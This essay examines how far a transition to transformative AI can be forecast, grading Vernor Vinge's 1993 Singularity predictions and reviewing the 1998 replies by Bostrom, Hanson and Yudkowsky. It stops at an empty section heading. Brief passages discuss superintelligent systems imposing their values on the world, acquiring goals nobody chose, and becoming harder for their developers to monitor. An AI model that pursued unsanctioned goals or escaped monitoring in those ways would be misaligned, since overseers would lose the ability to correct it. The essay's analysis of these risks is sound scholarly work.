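# How far the details of a transition to transformative AI can be predicted when its approach is visible

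## Seeing an event coming and knowing what it will be like

In March 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper on the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He called this event the Singularity because he thought people's models of the world would fail at that point. Vinge wrote that as the event drew nearer, it would "loom vaster and vaster over human affairs" until the idea became commonplace. But when it finally happened, it might "still be a great surprise and a greater unknown."

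Vinge claimed that the prospect of superhuman intelligence will dominate what people expect and plan for long before it arrives. He stated this flatly, but said only that how it arrives and what life is like afterwards "may" still surprise them. The two claims seem to conflict, since an event that everybody expects shouldn't surprise anybody. Whether both can hold depends on what exactly people expect.

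Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition concerns effects rather than ability, so a system could meet it without being cleverer than its makers, provided it was cheap and widely used. A superintelligence is an agent or system that far surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual work. The transition is the period in which transformative AI arrives and its main effects spread. Writers disagree about how fast AI would pass from human level to superintelligence. A hard takeoff would take hours to months, and a soft takeoff would take years to decades. In a soft takeoff, people can watch the early stages and correct their predictions about the later ones. Vinge thought the change would probably be faster than every earlier technical revolution, and that the step that set it off might surprise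 even the researchers who took it.

He credited the idea to two predecessors. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in his obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), arguing that a machine far better than every human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

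### Four questions

A forecast about the transition can address any of four questions: whether it happens, when, by what route, and what conditions follow. People often fail to separate these questions, and then let their judgment of one answer affect their judgment of the others.

Good answered all four, with very uneven confidence. He wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine, and that the machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. He thought the first one would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but that other machines would design its successors, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He said little about conditions, except that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He was wrong about the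 date, but his guess about neural circuitry looks much better, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks. Dismissing the whole paper in 2001 because of the missed date would have meant losing a good lead on the route.

A forecaster can reasonably be surer that an event will happen than of how it will happen. Vinge listed four ways to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the version of his paper that appeared in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, he wrote that having several routes was a further reason to expect the event. Suppose that each route has a 30% chance of success and that the four are independent. The chance that all of them fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or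 about 24%, so the event has a 76% chance of happening although no single route is likely to work. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Vinge himself said that three of his four routes depended on progress in computer hardware, and if all four succeed or fail together, the chance drops back to 30%.

In ordinary life, people can know that an event is coming without knowing what it will be like. A couple expecting their first child know roughly when it will arrive, so they can paint the room, arrange leave from work and budget for the next eighteen years. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) that they still cannot know what being parents will be like for them. She compares them to Mary, a neuroscientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned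 there every scientific fact about colour. When Mary leaves and sees something red, she learns what red looks like, which nothing in her earlier experience could have taught her. She also could not have known whether the sight would delight or frighten her. For Paul, having a first child is new in the same way, and it often changes the parent's core preferences too, so plans made before the birth may not suit what the parent wants afterwards.

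A reply in the same journal, *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), disputes how complete this ignorance is. It argues that new experiences resemble old ones in some respects, which gives people partial knowledge of them, often enough to estimate reasonably well how good or bad they would be. That seems right about parenthood, since most people have at least looked after somebody. How far it applies to a world with minds smarter than any human's is a separate dispute. The comparison is also loose because Paul writes about how an experience feels from the inside, whereas most of what people want to know about the transition is external, such as wages, laws and who holds power. Such facts are easier to learn in advance, at least when there is somebody to ask who has been through the event, as prospective parents can ask other parents, but nobody has lived through the transition.

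### Putting a number on it and keeping score

A probability forecast gives the chance that a precisely defined event will happen by a given date. A single forecast is hard to grade because even when 80% is the right estimate, the event fails to happen one time in five. Graders therefore collect many forecasts and check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen.

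The usual score is the one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each question, write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract that from the stated probability, and square the difference. The Brier score is the average over all the questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the stated probability, *o* the outcome and *N* the number of questions. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of five events, and four of them happen. Each of the four adds 0.04 (0.2 squared), the miss adds 0.64 (0.8 squared), and the average is 0.16. A forecaster who gives 100% to all five scores 0.20, because the miss adds 1. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

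The score depends both on calibration and on how well a forecaster distinguishes events that will happen from those that won't. A forecaster who had given 95% to the four events that happened and 20% to the one that did not would get 0.01, far better than the 80% forecaster, whose calibration on these five questions was perfect. Five questions also provide very little evidence, because even if 80% is exactly the right chance for every event, exactly four out of five will happen only about 41% of the time.

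Forecasts made in words, without probabilities, can't be assessed this way. Ulam remembered that von Neumann's guesses about the politics leading to the Second World War, and about its military course, were mostly "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it never came. Ulam suspected that he took too exclusively rational a view of history, perhaps because of his work on game theory. That explanation is plausible, but the record can't confirm it because Ulam reported no probability. One miss among many hits is about what a good forecaster should expect if "extremely likely" meant 90%, but it would be strong evidence of overconfidence if it meant 99.9%.

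### Surprises that never reach the score

An outcome can surprise a forecaster because she considered it and gave it a low probability, or because it is an unasked question, meaning that neither she nor anyone else thought to ask about it. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, explain the difference with a roulette wheel. A European wheel has pockets numbered 0 to 36, and an American wheel also has a 00. A gambler who knows about both kinds but wrongly believes she is at a European table has considered 00 and ruled it out. A gambler who has never heard of American roulette hasn't considered 00 at all, so she cannot give it any probability.

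Suppose this second gambler sits down at an American table and makes a separate forecast for each pocket she knows, 0 through 36, giving each a 1 in 37 chance. On an ordinary spin, the ball lands in one of these pockets and her Brier score is about 0.026. Now the ball lands on 00, which she has never seen. She thought each of her 37 events was unlikely, and none of them happened, so her score is about 0.0007. She scores best on the spin that astonishes her most. A long record would not reveal her mistake either, since each pocket she knows comes up 2.6% of the time and she forecasts 2.7%. The gambler who had considered 00 and given it no chance would get the worst possible score, 1, on that question.

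A good Brier score shows only that a forecaster did well on the questions she was asked. This is a serious limit when forecasting the transition to transformative AI, because a panel could predict the dates of a dozen AI milestones with good calibration and never be asked about the development that matters most to people's lives.

The obvious way to repair an incomplete list of outcomes is to add an entry for "something else", though that entry can't tell anyone what to prepare for. The economist G. L. S. Shackle built a theory of decision on possibility and surprise instead of probability. In Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Shackle's complaint begins with the rule that the probabilities of rival outcomes must add up to 1. A forecaster who has given three outcomes 50%, 30% and 20%, and then thinks of a fourth that deserves 10%, has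 to take those ten points from the other three, although she has learned nothing that counts against them. Shackle thought that reserving some probability for "something else" merely admitted that the list was incomplete. This goes a little too far, because a grader can check the reserved probability against how often, over many questions, the answer fell outside the list.

Forecasters' surprise also differs from the feeling of surprise, which doesn't depend only on probability. In an experiment described in *Making sense of surprise*, the psychologists Teigen and Keren asked people about a runner called Erik. When he was second behind a single leader, with the rest of the field far back, people gave him a 37.4% chance of winning. When he had several serious rivals, they gave him 14.1%. Yet they rated his victory as slightly more surprising in the race with one leader, at 4.16 against 3.96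 on a five-point scale. The gap is small, but its direction supports Vinge. People who definitely expect one outcome are surprised by any other, even a fairly likely one, so if the Singularity became a familiar idea in a single fixed form, that familiarity might add to the shock.

### Stories and conditions

A scenario forecast is a connected story of future events, offered as one plausible course. The method began with the military after the Second World War, when the US Department of Defense had to choose weapons that would take years to build and whose value depended on what the Soviet Union built in response. Derbyshire recounts that scenarios then spread to business through the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Shell's planners wrote a scenario of a coming oil crisis before the shocks of the 1970s, and the company cut its capacity, while its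 rivals were left with plants that no longer fitted the market. The planners deliberately left out probabilities, because people stopped examining a future once it was given a low probability, even when it could have done great damage.

Writing a scenario is one way to find unasked questions, because the writer has to say what happens next and who does it. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole scenario has only an 11% chance of coming true, so it is a poor criticism to say that events didn't happen exactly as written. It is fairer to check each claim against events, including their order and dates. Another test is whether people who read the scenario prepared better than those who did not. Shell passes this test, but it is only one celebrated success, and Derbyshire concedes that the field still lacks the empirical work to show which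 scenario techniques are effective.

Shackle would have objected to the probabilities as well as the list of outcomes. He held that probabilities come from repeatable trials, like coin tosses, and that some "crucial" decisions change the circumstances in which people made them, so nobody faces the same choice again. The transition fits that description about as well as anything could. Defenders of probability forecasts answer that a number can express a degree of belief without repeated trials, and that graders can pool unlike questions, such as elections and product launches, to learn whose numbers to trust. Both points are reasonable, but a good record is weaker evidence of judgement when the next question is less like the old ones.

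A conditional forecast is a claim about what will happen if an assumption holds, so it can be scored only once the assumption comes true. Until then, readers can check whether the conclusion follows from the assumption and how much of it the assumption already contained. Good's paper includes both an unconditional and a conditional forecast. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. None was, which gives that forecast a Brier score above 0.25. He also claimed that an intelligence explosion would follow the first such machine. After more than sixty years, this conditional forecast still can't be scored, because no machine has clearly met his definition.

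## Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast and how it has fared

Vinge warned of a surprise, but he also gave dates, routes and warning signs, many of which can be checked as of late 2026. He believed that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive "during the next thirty years", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because AI enthusiasts had already been making thirty-year promises for thirty years, and he didn't want his deadline to keep moving back.

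### The date

Vinge based the date mainly on computer hardware. In August 1992, the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is almost the same as Vinge's window.

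Some others at the workshop thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another group suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If computing power grew at the same rate, a thousandfold gain would take about ten doublings, or 20 years, and a gain of ten billion would take about 33 doublings, or 66 years. Computers would then match the brain around 2012 on the first estimate and around 2058 on the second. Vinge's date therefore depended on how much computing a single neuron does, which was still unsettled.

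Nobody had built a superhuman intelligence by March 2023, thirty years after Vinge's paper. In the abstract, Vinge was more cautious and predicted only that the "technological means" to create one would exist within thirty years. If a larger version of the AI systems of 2023 becomes superintelligent in 2029, that prediction will look accurate. But Vinge asked readers to hold him to a range of 2005 to 2030 for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He still called that range reasonable in notes he added in 2003, and Vinge (2010) repeated it at an AI conference.

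He was right about the lower limit. That deserves some credit, since Good's date had been too early. The upper limit has not passed.

If 2031 begins without a superintelligence, graders should mark Vinge's 1993 forecast wrong. A defender could argue that the 2030 limit applies only if the Singularity happens at all, so a world that never gets superintelligence would never prove him wrong. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, did say that the Singularity was "not at all a sure thing", only the most likely future that avoided catastrophe, and he devoted a later talk to the alternative, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007). But the defence is too generous, because in 1993 he wrote that he believed the event would occur.

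Nobody has established that a superintelligence in Vinge's sense exists, meaning one that surpasses humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* (November 2026) describes superintelligence as hypothetical, with no agreed threshold for its arrival, and notes that current systems still make basic errors in long projects. People close to the work expect it soon. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reports the view of Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that models no longer lack intelligence but still lack practical know-how and experimentation. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts who think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027.

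Part of the excitement came from mathematics, where the reports conflict. Raj reports that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic claimed on 21 November to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude, and that other mathematicians were still checking the proof. Outlook India reports only that Claude improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2% and that the hypothesis remains unsolved. Even a sound proof would not meet Vinge's definition, which requires superhuman ability in every field.

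### The routes

AI was one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. He thought intelligence amplification, his name for raising human intellect with computers and networks, was very likely a much easier route than pure AI. He argued that the hardest development problems are already solved in people, whereas AI researchers would first have to work out what people are and then build all of it into machines.

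This looks wrong so far. Meta and OpenAI, two of the companies that speak in 2026 of approaching superintelligence, expect to reach it with AI models. Vinge's argument failed because developers didn't need to work out what a mind is first. They trained artificial neural networks on huge amounts of data, and the networks acquired abilities that no programmer had written in. Vinge counted every improvement in people's access to information as amplification, so one could defend him by saying that a programmer who works with an AI model is an amplified human. But most of the recent improvement in that partnership has come from the model.

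He also thought the internet might bring about the Singularity before anything else on his list of amplification projects. Nobody has shown that a network has become superhumanly intelligent. The internet did contribute to AI in a way his essay doesn't mention, by supplying much of the text that companies use to train their models. He later gave up on biology as a route, giving it no separate entry in his 2010 list and remarking there that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context.

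Five years after the essay, Vinge (1998) ranked the possibilities in *Singularity*, a message that the economist Robin Hanson forwarded to an email list. As of 15 September 1998, he put a very hard takeoff from fine-grained distributed systems first, but he called it foolish to bet at that point. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) described such systems as small communicating processors embedded throughout the physical world, so that every object carries a record of what and where it is and can exchange data with nearby objects.

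Vinge ranked second the possibility that there would be no Singularity, because people would never get beyond ordinary software engineering and would fail to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle scenario named after Gregory Stock's book, in which humans and machines merge into a global superorganism. The fifth entry was an ellipsis.

Vinge's worst miss was leaving a pure AI project out of the four entries he named, though elsewhere in the message he gave AI a high chance of producing a hard takeoff. Companies run the leading models of 2026 in very large data centres, nearly the opposite of the tiny processors embedded in furniture that were his first choice. His first choice could still happen, but the current approach to superintelligence doesn't depend on it.

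### The signs to watch for

Vinge also predicted in 1993 that, if the Singularity were not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design work that further improvement required. Performance did not level off. In 2010, Vinge noted that computers had reached petaflops, or a million billion calculations per second, and seemed to be on track with Moravec's projections. Clock speeds stopped climbing in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept total performance growing by running many processors side by side.

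The missing sign is only weak evidence that he was right, since hardware can go on improving while nobody knows how to make it intelligent. In his 2003 notes, Vinge said that his 1993 discussion had left out the strongest argument against the Singularity, which was that people might build powerful enough computers and still fail to organise the parts. He gave this failure a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law":

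$$E_{\max} = k \log H$$

Here *H* is the effectiveness of the hardware, *E* is the effectiveness of the software running on it, and *k* is a constant. Each doubling of *H* adds the same amount to the software's effectiveness. Twenty years of Moore's law would multiply *H* by about a thousand, but that is only about ten doublings, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress in software.

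The law is hard to test because, as Vinge admitted in his 1998 replies to commentators, he had no measure of how effective software is. Some recent evidence mildly supports it. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines the length of task that AI completes in real work inside OpenAI, at an 80% success rate. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations from benchmark tests had predicted. A few months of data from one company can't establish a permanent limit, but they are a reason to keep Vinge's second entry on the list.

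Vinge's best prediction is in those 1998 replies. He wanted an early sign that would distinguish a future with a Singularity from one without it. He reasoned that large software disasters were a poor sign, because some would happen either way, and that programmers' methods would be more informative. If programmers kept building systems by deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic, biology-like methods for very powerful hardware, he thought the Singularity was probably coming, and that in "ten or fifteen years" biological terms might best describe the most powerful systems.

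Programmers did turn to such methods. Neural networks are loosely modelled on the brain, and developers train them instead of specifying their behaviour line by line. In 2012, within Vinge's ten to fifteen years, a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, though such networks took longer to become the most powerful systems overall.

In his April 2005 talk, Vinge added details that have held up well. He named neural nets among the biological models, described programming as "an exercise in training/teaching", and predicted that software would waste computing resources on a huge scale and that the exact source of the waste would be hard to find. Developers in 2026 have trouble seeing what happens inside their models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) states that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

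Researchers had already worked on neural networks for decades when Vinge made his 1993 forecast. He added a reason to treat their success in large systems as a sign of a coming Singularity. Such networks have since succeeded in large systems, but whether a Singularity will follow is still an open question.

### Work and the spread of ideas

Vinge expected automation to replace "higher and higher level jobs" until only a small elite did productive work and true technological unemployment set in. In 1998, he narrowed this to persistent unemployment, as opposed to jobs moving between sectors. As a related sign, he added that the most effective research organisations would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers.

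Vinge was right that automation would move up into skilled work. According to Outlook India, AI systems already write code, run experiments and analyse results, and Anthropic is handing a growing share of its development work to AI agents, though no AI has yet developed its own successor without human help. Workers who hand over some tasks may keep their jobs or move to others, so whether automation will cause lasting unemployment is still an open question.

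Vinge's claim that ideas would spread ever faster is the hardest to grade because he proposed no way to measure it. In the 1993 essay, he guessed that the time a new idea took to enter general culture had fallen from decades to about eighteen months, then joked that he might be losing his imagination with age. His own idea spread more slowly than that. He first wrote about the Singularity in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and it took about four decades to become a common topic among the heads of large companies.

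### The trigger and the ban

Vinge imagined that the researchers who set off the Singularity would be surprised, and would protest that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. The models of 2026 are far from catatonic, and many researchers are watching for an intelligence explosion. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that one is under way.

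OpenAI proposes to track the approach of transformative AI by a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, which the company calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. If that works, developers should know roughly where they are, but they still won't know which training run will produce an ability nobody planned for, so this item in Vinge's forecast remains open. In September 2005, Vinge described a hard takeoff as one that might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. People could have ample general warning of a transition that still starts abruptly, just as they can know for weeks that a slope is likely to avalanche without knowing the hour.

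Vinge was more definite that bans would fail. Even if every government feared the Singularity, he wrote in 1993, the economic and military advantages of automation were so compelling that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Nobody has tried a worldwide ban, so this claim hasn't been tested yet. The nearest test is a voluntary one by OpenAI, which says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, at "a real competitive cost".

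Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported on 30 November that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted AI labs to agree on limits and to require safeguards before each step up. The pause shows that a leading company can stop for a while despite competition. But OpenAI asks for shared standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind, and the risk of falling behind is the pressure Vinge described. OpenAI also still says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

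### The grades

| Prediction | Grade in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No superhuman intelligence before 2005 | Right | Outlook India still calls it hypothetical in 2026 |
| Superhuman intelligence by 2030 | Open | The limit has not passed; Croxton reports experts who think 2027 possible |
| Route: AI | Open, but in the lead | Raj reports Wang's claim that models no longer lack intelligence |
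| Routes: networks that wake up, human-computer interfaces, biology | Open | No route has reached superintelligence, which Outlook India calls hypothetical |
| Amplification much easier than pure AI | Wrong so far | OpenAI speaks of approaching superintelligence by building smarter AI |
| Automation of ever higher-level jobs | Right about tasks, open on lasting unemployment | Outlook India on coding, experiments and analysis |
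| Ideas spread ever faster | Open | Vinge gave no measure; Raj shows an executive discussing superintelligence publicly, four decades after Vinge's first article |
| Trigger unexpected even to the researchers | Open | Naam doubts that a runaway has begun |
| Competition defeats any ban | Open | Constantin reports a proposal for limits, not a ban |
| Sign of failure: hardware levels off in the early 2000s | The sign did not appear | Vinge found hardware still on track in 2010, and OpenAI reports growing capabilities in 2026 |
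| 1998 ranking, led by fine-grained distributed systems | Wrong so far about the leading route | OpenAI and Raj both describe an approach through AI models |
| 1998 diagnostic: a turn to biology-like methods | Right about the methods, open on what follows | OpenAI on models that are hard to monitor |

Vinge did best on signs of the approach, especially the change in how programmers build large systems, and worst on the order of the routes to superhuman intelligence. This comparison somewhat favours the signs, because almost nothing else in the forecast can be confirmed before the Singularity. Still, Vinge expected the difference, saying in 2010 that people knew no more than before about the world after the Singularity, but that the run-up to it "should be a more tractable question".

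Vinge's unranked 1993 list of routes has also held up better than his 1998 ranking, because it included AI, the route that now leads. Someone who prepared only for the four routes he named in 1998 would have been watching embedded processors instead.

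## What can be known in advance about a world with smarter agents

Vinge traced his doubts about prediction to his own early fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence a computer amplifies, and the obvious sequel was a story about the first amplified human. He once tried to write something similar, but the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that Campbell had noticed a general limit. Writers can extrapolate a technology when the characters who use it are about as clever as the writers themselves, but not when the characters are much cleverer.

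Forecasters predict what people will do partly by imagining what they would do themselves and partly by extending past trends. Both methods become unreliable when agents are smarter than the forecaster, because such agents would notice options she misses and because past trends came from human decisions. If these agents also design the new technologies and run much of the economy, almost everything else she wants to predict becomes hard to predict too. In a 1995 interview, Vinge compared people in such a world to goldfish in ours, "permanently clueless" about what goes on around them.

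Vinge also argued that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run "what-ifs" in their heads, while natural selection can only test a design by trying it in the world. He thought machines that ran such simulations much faster still would be a comparable leap. If he was right, forecasters would have little time to learn from their early mistakes.

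*Re: The Singularity*, a mailing-list message about Vinge's idea, points out that people in 1798 couldn't predict how 1898 would turn out. According to the message, Vinge worried that people would be unable even to imagine the possibilities, which is worse than this ordinary ignorance about the future. The gambler who had never heard of a 00 pocket had this problem with one outcome on one wheel. Vinge thought people would have it with most of the important questions at once.

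### The replies of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson wanted critics to examine Vinge's singularity concept properly. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment in 1998, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. The comments later appeared as *Vinge's Singularity Concept*, by David Brin and others.

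The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people used "the singularity" for three separate claims. He called them Verticality, that technological development becomes extremely fast; Superintelligence, that superhuman AI is created; and Unpredictability, that beyond some point people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. He doubted Unpredictability, even assuming the other two claims were true.

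He pointed out that Unpredictability is much stronger than the claim that people know little about the world after the Singularity, since it means that they can't know more. In that case, nobody would have a reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because nobody could tell which present actions would help. This is a good reason to hope that Unpredictability is false, but it isn't evidence against it. Anyone who claims that the outcome is unknowable and also recommends a policy for improving it, however, contradicts themselves.

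Bostrom argued against Unpredictability by giving predictions that he thought people could already make. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere that grew at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected that if several independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable.

Bostrom's most ambitious proposal was the track hypothesis. It holds that people will create the first superintelligence, or become it, and so can influence its values. The superintelligence will keep its most fundamental values, and its technology will be good enough to make the world conform to them. The world will then move towards the state that best satisfies those values, and Bostrom called this state an attractor. If the people with most influence at the time hold one of a few plausible sets of values, history can take only a few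 tracks. A forecaster could then predict a great deal by finding out who is likely to build the first superintelligence and what they want.

Each step can be challenged. It is fairly plausible that values stay fixed, because an agent that judges a proposed change by its present values will usually reject it. The claim that creators pass on their own values looks weaker now than it did in 1998. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence could have unintended values, but only if somebody made a serious mistake. His example was a machine that turns the universe into park benches, and he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one. Developers now train their systems, and a system could acquire a goal that nobody chose even if nobody did anything so strange. If that is likely, a forecaster can learn much less from studying the developers' values, and there are no longer only a few possible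 tracks.

The hypothesis also works best with a single dominant agent. Bostrom suspected that there might be only one, but if there are several with different values, it might be that none of them gets the world it wants.

Bostrom admitted that even if the hypothesis is true, it predicts the final outcome but little about what life would be like then. If a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible, people might be unable to work out which physical structures would produce the most pleasure, or to imagine how the experiences would feel. The hypothesis would also give them no information about the order of events leading to that outcome, or about which institutions would survive.

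Hanson argued that the goldfish comparison works only if intelligence is a single scale on which no creature can understand another far above it. He thought the important difference was between minds that can think abstractly and minds that can't. Goldfish don't understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. Humans have general language and sciences of the mind, so they can learn a lot about minds that outdo them in many ways. When a problem is too complex for one person, a group can often manage it. Hanson thought our view of the future fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending at a wall.

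Hanson's reply makes a strong case about what people could eventually understand, but a forecaster needs to understand it in time to make predictions. *Re: The Singularity* allows that people might come to understand a superintelligence in detail, but compares them to an old processor trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day. By the time they had worked out one of its plans, that plan would be obsolete. Hanson's point still holds for facts that change slowly, such as an agent's general aims or the physical limits on what it can do, but it helps much less with predicting the order of events.

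In a list discussion, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated how much lesser creatures can predict about greater ones. Hal Finney argued that even insects do it well enough for their own purposes. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside people without any idea of what people are doing. Similarly, humans might correctly predict a few simple things about a superintelligence while missing almost all of its mental life. But insects got their useful instincts through natural selection, in which huge numbers of badly adapted insects died, whereas people would want a working model before their first encounter with a superintelligence.

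Damien Sullivan, another contributor, thought that companies and markets were already superhuman in some ways, since they make things that no single person fully understands. He imagined humans dissolving into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist recorded only a modest increase in national output. In this extreme case, output could be easy to forecast even though no novelist could describe what living there was like. L. A. Paul's argument about parenthood concerned the same gap between the facts of an event and the experience of it.

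### What Vinge gave up

Vinge retreated to the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he said he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years.

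He was moved by the possibility that the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no cleverer than a person. Most of what happens in a human mind is already unconscious. A superhuman might resemble somebody with extraordinarily good intuition, whose unconscious processes coordinated vast amounts of information and passed the results to the self-aware part. People could perhaps get to know such a creature fairly well and still have no idea how it reached its conclusions.

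Despite his concessions, Vinge wrote on 19 September that the change was very likely to be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, jokingly adding "or a goldfish". Some contributors preferred to call the Singularity a horizon, which recedes as people grow more intelligent and see further. Vinge objected that this suggests the same person moving on to new places. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but that leaves out most of what has happened. He also expected that minds able to merge and divide would make the idea of a persistent self harder to apply.

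Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and disputed the timing instead. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that a billion years of technical progress could produce a world that is very hard to envision now. Vinge claimed that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson thought he had given little argument for it. By 16 September, Hanson was complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did.

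That complaint is fair, because Vinge gave no measure of how much less understandable the new progress would be. But his claim that superintelligence can be widely expected and still surprise people requires only that many of the important details can't be known in advance, and neither Hanson nor Bostrom denied that. Vinge also wrote that if takeoff is soft, speculating about what superhumans might be like is "a matter of life and death", so he can hardly have thought such speculation was hopeless.

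### Predicting the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who took part in the 1998 discussion, later described a kind of knowledge that falls between Vinge's wall and ordinary prediction. In his *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he can confidently predict that they will reach the airport. He would make the same prediction if they had started from a different house and taken different turns. To make it, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan, and knows the city well enough to get him there.

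*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, states that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anybody who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Yet the more confident people are in a chess program's strength, the more confident they are that it will win. Being less sure of a smarter agent's next action but more sure of the result it will bring about is called Vingean uncertainty.

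Suppose a forecaster is playing chess against Deep Blue, which has 20 legal moves. She has no idea which one it will play, so she gives each a 5% chance. If a random player that draws its move from her probabilities took Deep Blue's place, her beliefs about the next move would be the same. If she makes a separate forecast for each of the 20 moves, her Brier score is 0.0475 whichever opponent she faces and whichever move it makes. But she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat the random player easily.

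She gives each of Deep Blue's possible moves 5% because she can't work out which is best, whereas the random player actually chooses each move 5% of the time. Suppose that only one of the 20 moves saves the game, and she can't tell which. If Deep Blue reliably finds it, the chance that Deep Blue plays the saving move is close to 100%, even though she gives each particular move only 5%. The random player has a 5% chance of playing it.

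So if Deep Blue makes a move that looks terrible, she should suspect it is better than it looks, but if the random player makes the same move, she should think she is closer to winning. The difference between the two players also builds up over a game. Even if half the legal moves in every position were sound, a random player would make ten sound moves in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

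The same reasoning explains what it means to believe that one agent is smarter than another. Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their moves apart, so in any position he would predict the same move from either man. His belief that Kasparov is better is a prediction that Kasparov will win, which the result can prove wrong.

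One reader replied that this is not mysterious, because a thermostat also makes an outcome predictable when the steps towards it are not. Someone who sets a room to 20°C can predict its temperature indefinitely without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This seems right. The forecaster can predict the outcome because a reliable process keeps correcting its course towards a known target. Intelligence matters because it lets an agent reach more difficult targets in a wider range of conditions.

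Another reader objected to Vinge's Principle itself, arguing that a person with enough paper and time could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand and so predict every move. That is true, but the person would just be running Deep Blue very slowly, and Arbital limits the claim about chess programs to people without machine aid. The objection matters more for developers, who have machine aid. They can run an AI system on test cases before releasing it and see what it does, even if they are less capable than it is. But they learn how it behaves only in the situations they test, and a transition would create many new ones.

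### Where knowing the goal doesn't help

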